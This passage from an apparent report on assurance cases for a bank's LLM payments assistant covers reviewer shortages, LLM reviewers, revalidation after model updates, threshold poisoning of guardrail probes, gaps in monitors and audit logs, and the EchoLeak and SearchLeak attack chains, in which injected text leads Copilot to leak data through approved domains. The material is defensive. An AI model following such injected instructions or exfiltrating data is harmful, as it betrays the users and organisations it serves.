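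The recommended approach is to start work on hazards before development and continue until the system goes out of use. The developer first tries to remove each hazard. If that is impossible, the developer makes the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A bank that followed this order would ask whether customers need an assistant that can send money before discussing a €250 limit on transfers.

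This criticism weakens the bank's case for Goal 2 more than its case for Goal 1. The bank can explain how it chose the payment limits, but it bought the model ready-made and has little evidence about it except tests of the finished product. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a better argument, but its evidence comes from published research instead of a deployed system, so it shows how to organise such a case but not whether a developer could complete one.

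### Who can judge the case?

According to Yu and colleagues, the developer usually reviews an assurance case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority's reviewers generally know less about the system than its developers do. If they also have to piece the argument together from hundreds of pages, they may check the presentation rather than the reasoning. Haddon-Cave found a similar fault in military audits, which tended to examine the process used to produce a case rather than whether the case was right.

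Leveson doubts that regulators can find enough experts to evaluate assurance cases, because each applicant may use a different kind of argument. One European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex to understand, so he relied on the applicants' probability calculations. She asked how he knew the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

Regulators may also have too few inspectors to check the cases. When Leveson wrote, Norway had about 100 specialists to oversee 105 offshore installations, and Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, so Leveson expected that using safety cases there would leave installations without adequate oversight.

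For the payments assistant, a reviewer must understand payment software, attacks on LLMs and the statistics of the tests. Few people know all three, so a supervisor would probably need a small team. The team should receive the code that enforces the limits, a copy of the assistant to attack, and the reports of every test campaign, including those the bank failed. It should also see the defeaters the bank dismissed and the bank's reasons for dismissing them, because a biased author is most likely to have made mistakes there.

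Companies often refuse to disclose such material. Leveson objects that trade secrets keep safety cases from the public and from independent experts. The bank may not even have the information, because the model's supplier can keep the training methods and filters secret.

The bank would have trouble citing security as a reason to keep its own design secret. Goal 1 has to hold against the attacker in Context 2, so if publishing the design made the assistant unsafe, Goal 1 would be false. The bank does have good reason to withhold customers' data and attack texts that still work, but it can show both to a supervisor in confidence. It can also support Goal 1 without any secrets from the model's supplier.

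### LLMs as reviewers

An LLM could read a 500-page case in minutes, which makes automated review attractive to a supervisor with few staff. Yu and colleagues had four LLMs review four cases written in GSN, using three styles of prompt and repeating each review five times. A human expert then rated the 960 reviews.

When given step-by-step instructions, the models produced mostly informative reviews. DeepSeek-R1, for example, identified an unsupported claim in the safety case for a drug pump that overdoses would be prevented. All four models also sometimes made things up, such as references to parts of the argument that did not exist. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed to correct and refine the results.

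The models' scores for the same case agreed about as often as chance would predict. The statistic may understate their agreement, because it tends to be low when scores cluster, and most average scores were close to the middle of a five-point scale. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so the error rates do not carry over to them. But stronger models would also be hard to test, because companies keep real cases secret and there is no public set of expert reviews to compare with.

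In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works and found no demonstration that LLMs do either task effectively. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation. Others checked whether it could reproduce published arguments or defeaters, which it might have seen in training. In one study, an LLM fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising an LLM differs from reviewing a case, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A checklist of common defeaters might help a human reviewer as much as an LLM would.

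An LLM used to review a case about prompt injection may itself be vulnerable to injection. The test reports may contain the texts that hijacked the assistant, and one of those texts might also hijack the reviewer. A dishonest author could even hide an instruction to approve the case. A supervisor can use an LLM to suggest defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong), which people can then check, but should not rely on an LLM to establish that there are none.

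## What keeps the case valid after deployment?

The bank's assurance case covers only the release of the payments assistant named in Context 1. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so even a bank that is happy with its model has to move to a new release. Parts of the case can also become false while the assistant stays the same, because attackers keep learning.

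### What can break the case?

Before the release, the bank can write down which events reopen which parts of the case:

| Event | What it breaks | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Context 1 (the named release) and the support for Goal 2 | Adaptive attack tests (Solutions 2.1 and 2.2); filter settings |
| Some requests fall back to another model | Context 1 and Goal 2, for those requests | Attack tests on every model that may answer |
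| The bank adds a tool | Context 5 (the list of actions) and Goal 1.1 | Review of access rights; a new goal for the new action |
| The bank adds a data source | Strategy 3 (the list of channels) and Goal 1.5.9 | List of everyone who can write to the source; attack tests through it |
| The bank changes the system prompt | Context 1 and Goal 2 | Attack tests; tests of ordinary requests |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | Solutions 2.1 and 2.2, or Assumption 1 if the attack takes over the confirmation screen | A new test campaign that starts from the published attack |
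| An attack succeeds in live use | The goal whose limit it exceeded, and Goal 3.1 if staff noticed late | Tests of the repair; records of detection and refunds |

The bank can reuse its evidence for the payment limit (Goal 1.2) with a new model, but almost every event reopens Goal 2. Momcilovic and colleagues likewise write that if a developer trains a model further, any argument about its guardrails needs new evidence.

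A newer model can be less resistant to prompt injection than the one it replaces. In Anthropic's July browser tests without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against the newer Opus 5. When the models used a computer through its screen, attempts succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (2.25%) than against Opus 5 (0.54%). A bank that moved from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 might have become more or less exposed, depending on what its assistant does.

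A fallback can change the model without an update. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, pass suspicious requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, against which 31.5% of attempts succeeded in the same browser tests. Anthropic considers the whole system safer with the fallback, because a less capable model gives less help to a user who wants to do harm. But in an injection the bank's customer is the victim, and gains nothing from a less capable model. An attacker might trigger the fallback by making a payment reference resemble a request for help with hacking.

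Updating a model can also change how the filters around it behave. Some filters are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each one to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with its successor without changing the probes. In ten of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which made the probe more permissive than intended.

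The usual check missed these failures because it tests only whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

The owner can reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. This works only if the stored prompts are harmless. In a set of 1,000, ten prompts score above the threshold, so ten malicious texts with very high scores can fill all ten places and push the threshold far upwards. When Shire and Kim poisoned 1% of the set this way, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The bank should calibrate such a filter on payment references that its staff have checked, not on last week's unchecked payments.

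### Retesting after a change

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh one. It also defines a simple measure of how much the behaviour has changed:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, refusing or acting. Suppose the bank stores 2,000 requests, some with planted attacks, and the outcome changes for 30 of them, so D is 1.5%. If 15 requests changed from refusal to payment and 15 from payment to refusal, the total number of payments stays the same, and a report of totals would not show the changes. Staff need to read the 15 new payments.

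No shortcut seems to replace this comparison. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on ordinary benchmarks and found that average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at particular questions. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which questions those were. D counts both honest and misleading answers as "answering", so people still have to read a sample.

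The ordinary software around the model needs its own tests. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 cases in 11 software projects in which a monitor kept running but its evidence never reached the point where the software decides. In one case, from the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, more thorough testing of the detector would not have prevented the failure. The detector recognised forbidden text, but the software never passed the result to the code that blocks output, so the text went through.

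Liao proposes placing a harmless marker only in the part of the data that the change affected, then checking that the monitor detects it and that the block follows. If the bank's new invoice format has a separate field for notes, for example, testers have to put the marker in that field alone. If they put it in every field, the filter may catch it in an old one and the test will pass even if the filter never reads the notes. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, the ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault. Liao chose these cases on purpose, so they don't show how common the problem is, and a random batch of 55 code changes contained no such faults.

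The bank can then release a change in stages. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes running a new guardrail beside the old one on live traffic before relying on it, and keeping the old one ready so that it can be restored immediately. This trial shows how often the new guardrail would disrupt honest customers, but it gives little evidence about attacks unless somebody attacks during the trial.

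### Can software keep the case up to date?

Some developers release new versions every week or even every day, far too often to revise a long document by hand. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes a framework that regenerates the evidence automatically:

1. Each test produces a machine-readable assertion. It states the property, the metric, the result and the test conditions, and links to the logs. It also contains a hash of the component tested, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
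2. Rules combine the assertions into larger claims. For example, a claim that a chatbot is truthful might hold only while its data are accurate and its search function works.
3. When a developer changes a component, the software finds every claim that depends on it and rechecks only those.
4. A gate compares the results with a written policy and blocks the release if any result falls short.
5. After the release, a monitoring service keeps adding assertions from live use.

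Zhao's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers merge 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate with 2,000 rated 80%, and the software calculates a new rating of 92%. Some weeks after release, the share of factual errors in live answers rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and an automatic return to the previous version above 4%, so the rise triggers both.

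The framework would suit parts of the bank's case very well. Software can rerun the payment limit tests, compare the assistant's tools with the list in Context 5, repeat old attacks, and block a release whose test report belongs to another version. The example works less well for injection. A weighted average makes sense for accidental errors, but an attacker can succeed with one hostile invoice among 10,000. The monitoring service also needs a program that recognises wrong answers, and the bank has no program that recognises misleading ones.

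Rolling back to the previous version helps when the new version caused the problem. If a newly published attack caused it, the previous version may be more vulnerable, as Opus 4.8 probably would be compared with Opus 5. Switching off the payment tool is a safer automatic response.

A more basic problem is that the hash proves which file the testers used, but not that they attacked it competently. A bank that rents a model over the internet never receives the file at all. Zhao accepts that some properties can't be measured, and proposes that experts sign a review before the gate opens. The software can check that somebody signed, but not whether they thought hard about which channels the list was missing.

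### Is a quiet year good evidence?

A successful injection can look like normal work. For example, the assistant might read an invoice, request a payment within the limit and tell the customer that it has paid. If the bank's monitors raise no alarm for a year, there may have been no injections, or the monitors may have missed them.

A lack of alerts is stronger evidence against successful injections when the monitors have a higher detection rate. Suppose five injections succeed in a year and the monitors have an independent 10% chance of detecting each. The probability that they miss all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the chance of detecting each is 90%, the probability of missing all five falls to 1 in 100,000. On the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of evidence, which has a maximum of 1, a year without alerts scores about 0.26 as evidence against five successful injections with the weaker monitors and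 almost 1 with the stronger ones.

The bank can use the planted injections in Solution 3.1 to learn which kind of monitors it has. If the monitoring team finds all 60 injections in a varied set, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the team misses at most about 5% of such injections. This figure applies only to injections like the planted ones, so it doesn't cover forged invoices. The bank should repeat the exercise after each change, without warning the team.

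Logs let the bank correct its mistakes later. If a researcher publishes a new attack in March, the bank can search its records from January for anything similar. For this, it has to log every text the model received and its source, which model answered, and every tool call the model requested, including those the software blocked.

Logs can have gaps too. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot assistant could leave only an empty entry in the audit log when a user asked it to summarise a company file without linking to it, as heise online's *AI assistant* reports. Zack Korman, technology chief at a software company, noticed this in July. According to Pistachio's site, Microsoft said in August that it did not plan to disclose the problem, and logs from before 18 August may be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to record some administrative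 actions that Microsoft had listed as logged.

A bank that searched such a log for traces of an attack could have found none and wrongly concluded that no attack had occurred. It can test a log much as it would test a filter, by performing a known action and checking for the entry.

### What Copilot's flaws should have changed

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack on it that began with a single email and required no click from the recipient. The email read like ordinary business text, so it got past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the model followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer.

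Two more safeguards should have stopped the leak. One removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written another way. The other let the app load content only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, and that service passed the data on. The employee would have seen something like a broken image.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

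Suppose a bank that used Copilot had written an assurance case with the goal "showing an answer cannot send data outside the bank". It might have supported that goal with a test report on the classifier, a description of the link filter and the list of approved domains. All three documents could have been accurate even though the goal was false. Microsoft had known since January that the claim was wrong, but the bank's committee would have relied on it until June without knowing this. Microsoft had a good reason for secrecy, since an early announcement would have helped attackers.

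A narrow revision of the case would have recorded only that Microsoft had blocked this kind of link and closed this route. That would have been inadequate a year later, when Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack chain in Copilot. The attack started when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions. The browser loaded part of Copilot's answer before the safeguard had cleaned it. An approved Microsoft service, this time the Bing search engine, then fetched an outside address that contained the stolen data.

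Varonis sells data security products, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and, as The Next Web reports, rated it critical. Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

EchoLeak should have led to a broader goal, such as "no approved service fetches an address that the assistant chose", with a test of every service on the list. A stronger goal is that the app loads nothing automatically from an answer. The payments assistant needs the stronger goal under Goal 1.5, with tests of what the app does while an answer is still appearing. Strategy 3 also needs a new channel if a link can open the assistant with a question already filled in.

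Varonis had already found that attackers could put instructions for the consumer version of Copilot in a link. An attack on a related product should therefore also reopen the assurance case.

Outsiders found the gaps in the logs and both chains. The bank can encourage outside testing with a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who makes a test account exceed the limits in Context 3. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the limits hold unless the bank records how many people tried, for how long and for what reward.

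### What the bank needs from its supplier

A system card helps the bank choose a model. The bank can compare the results for settings similar to its own, see which safeguards were active in the tests, and learn whether some requests go to another model. It has to test everything it added itself, including the system prompt, tools, filters and channels.

It may also struggle to confirm that the card describes the model it is renting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model suppliers, seven of which publish safety measurements. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model in the published evaluation. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used one model name for ten successive releases over 19 months. These findings rest on public information, so they show only that customers could not rule out secret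 model changes, not that any supplier makes them.

Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply. The bank should therefore run its tests through the service its customers will use.

To keep the case current, the bank would need a contract that provides:

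- a fixed model version, a retirement date, and enough overlap with the next version for a full test campaign;
- notice before the supplier changes the model, its hidden instructions, its classifiers or the rules for passing requests to other models;
- a record with each answer of which model produced it;
- permission to attack the system, because six of the nine suppliers have terms that restrict benchmarking or might be read that way;
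- confidential warning of serious injection flaws and gaps in the logs, if possible before the repair is ready.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to require some of this. They propose that suppliers disclose every change to a component, update their documentation when behaviour drifts beyond a set threshold, and re-evaluate the system when its capabilities or refusals change substantially. Until regulators do, a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can send the same few hundred requests every day, watch for sudden changes in the responses, and base as much of the case as possible on Goal 1.

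### When should the bank restrict the assistant?

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most research on monitoring describes local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and audit evidence. The bank can make the connection by tying each alarm to a goal and a response. The risk committee should agree on these before the release, when nobody has to admit that a popular product has gone wrong. With invented thresholds, the rules might be:

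| Signal | In doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One unconfirmed payment takes a customer above €250 in 24 hours | Goal 1.2 | Switch off the payment tool until the bank has repaired and retested the code |
| The monitoring team misses two of 20 planted injections | Goal 3.1 | Halve the bank-wide daily limit until the team passes a new exercise |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Context 1 and Goal 2 | Require confirmation of every payment until the attack tests are complete |
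| Refused tool calls reach three times their usual number | Goal 2 | Investigate within a day |
| Misleading answers in the weekly sample exceed the committee's limit | Goal 2 | Withdraw the LLM and show transactions and totals with ordinary code |

The response to refused tool calls is deliberately mild because an attacker can cause them cheaply. If a burst of strange payment references switched off the assistant, anyone could spend a few euros to disable it for every customer. A payment above the limit calls for a stronger response because it proves that the enforcing code has failed, no matter who caused the payment.

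The case also needs an expiry date, because its evidence can go out of date without triggering an alarm. The July coding results for Opus 5, for example, were out of date by September, largely because the automated attacker had improved. A bank's own systems would not have alerted it to this. The attack tests under Goal 2 might reasonably expire after three months. If the bank has not renewed them by then, the assistant should no longer be allowed to make unconfirmed payments, and the committee should decide whether it may continue writing answers.
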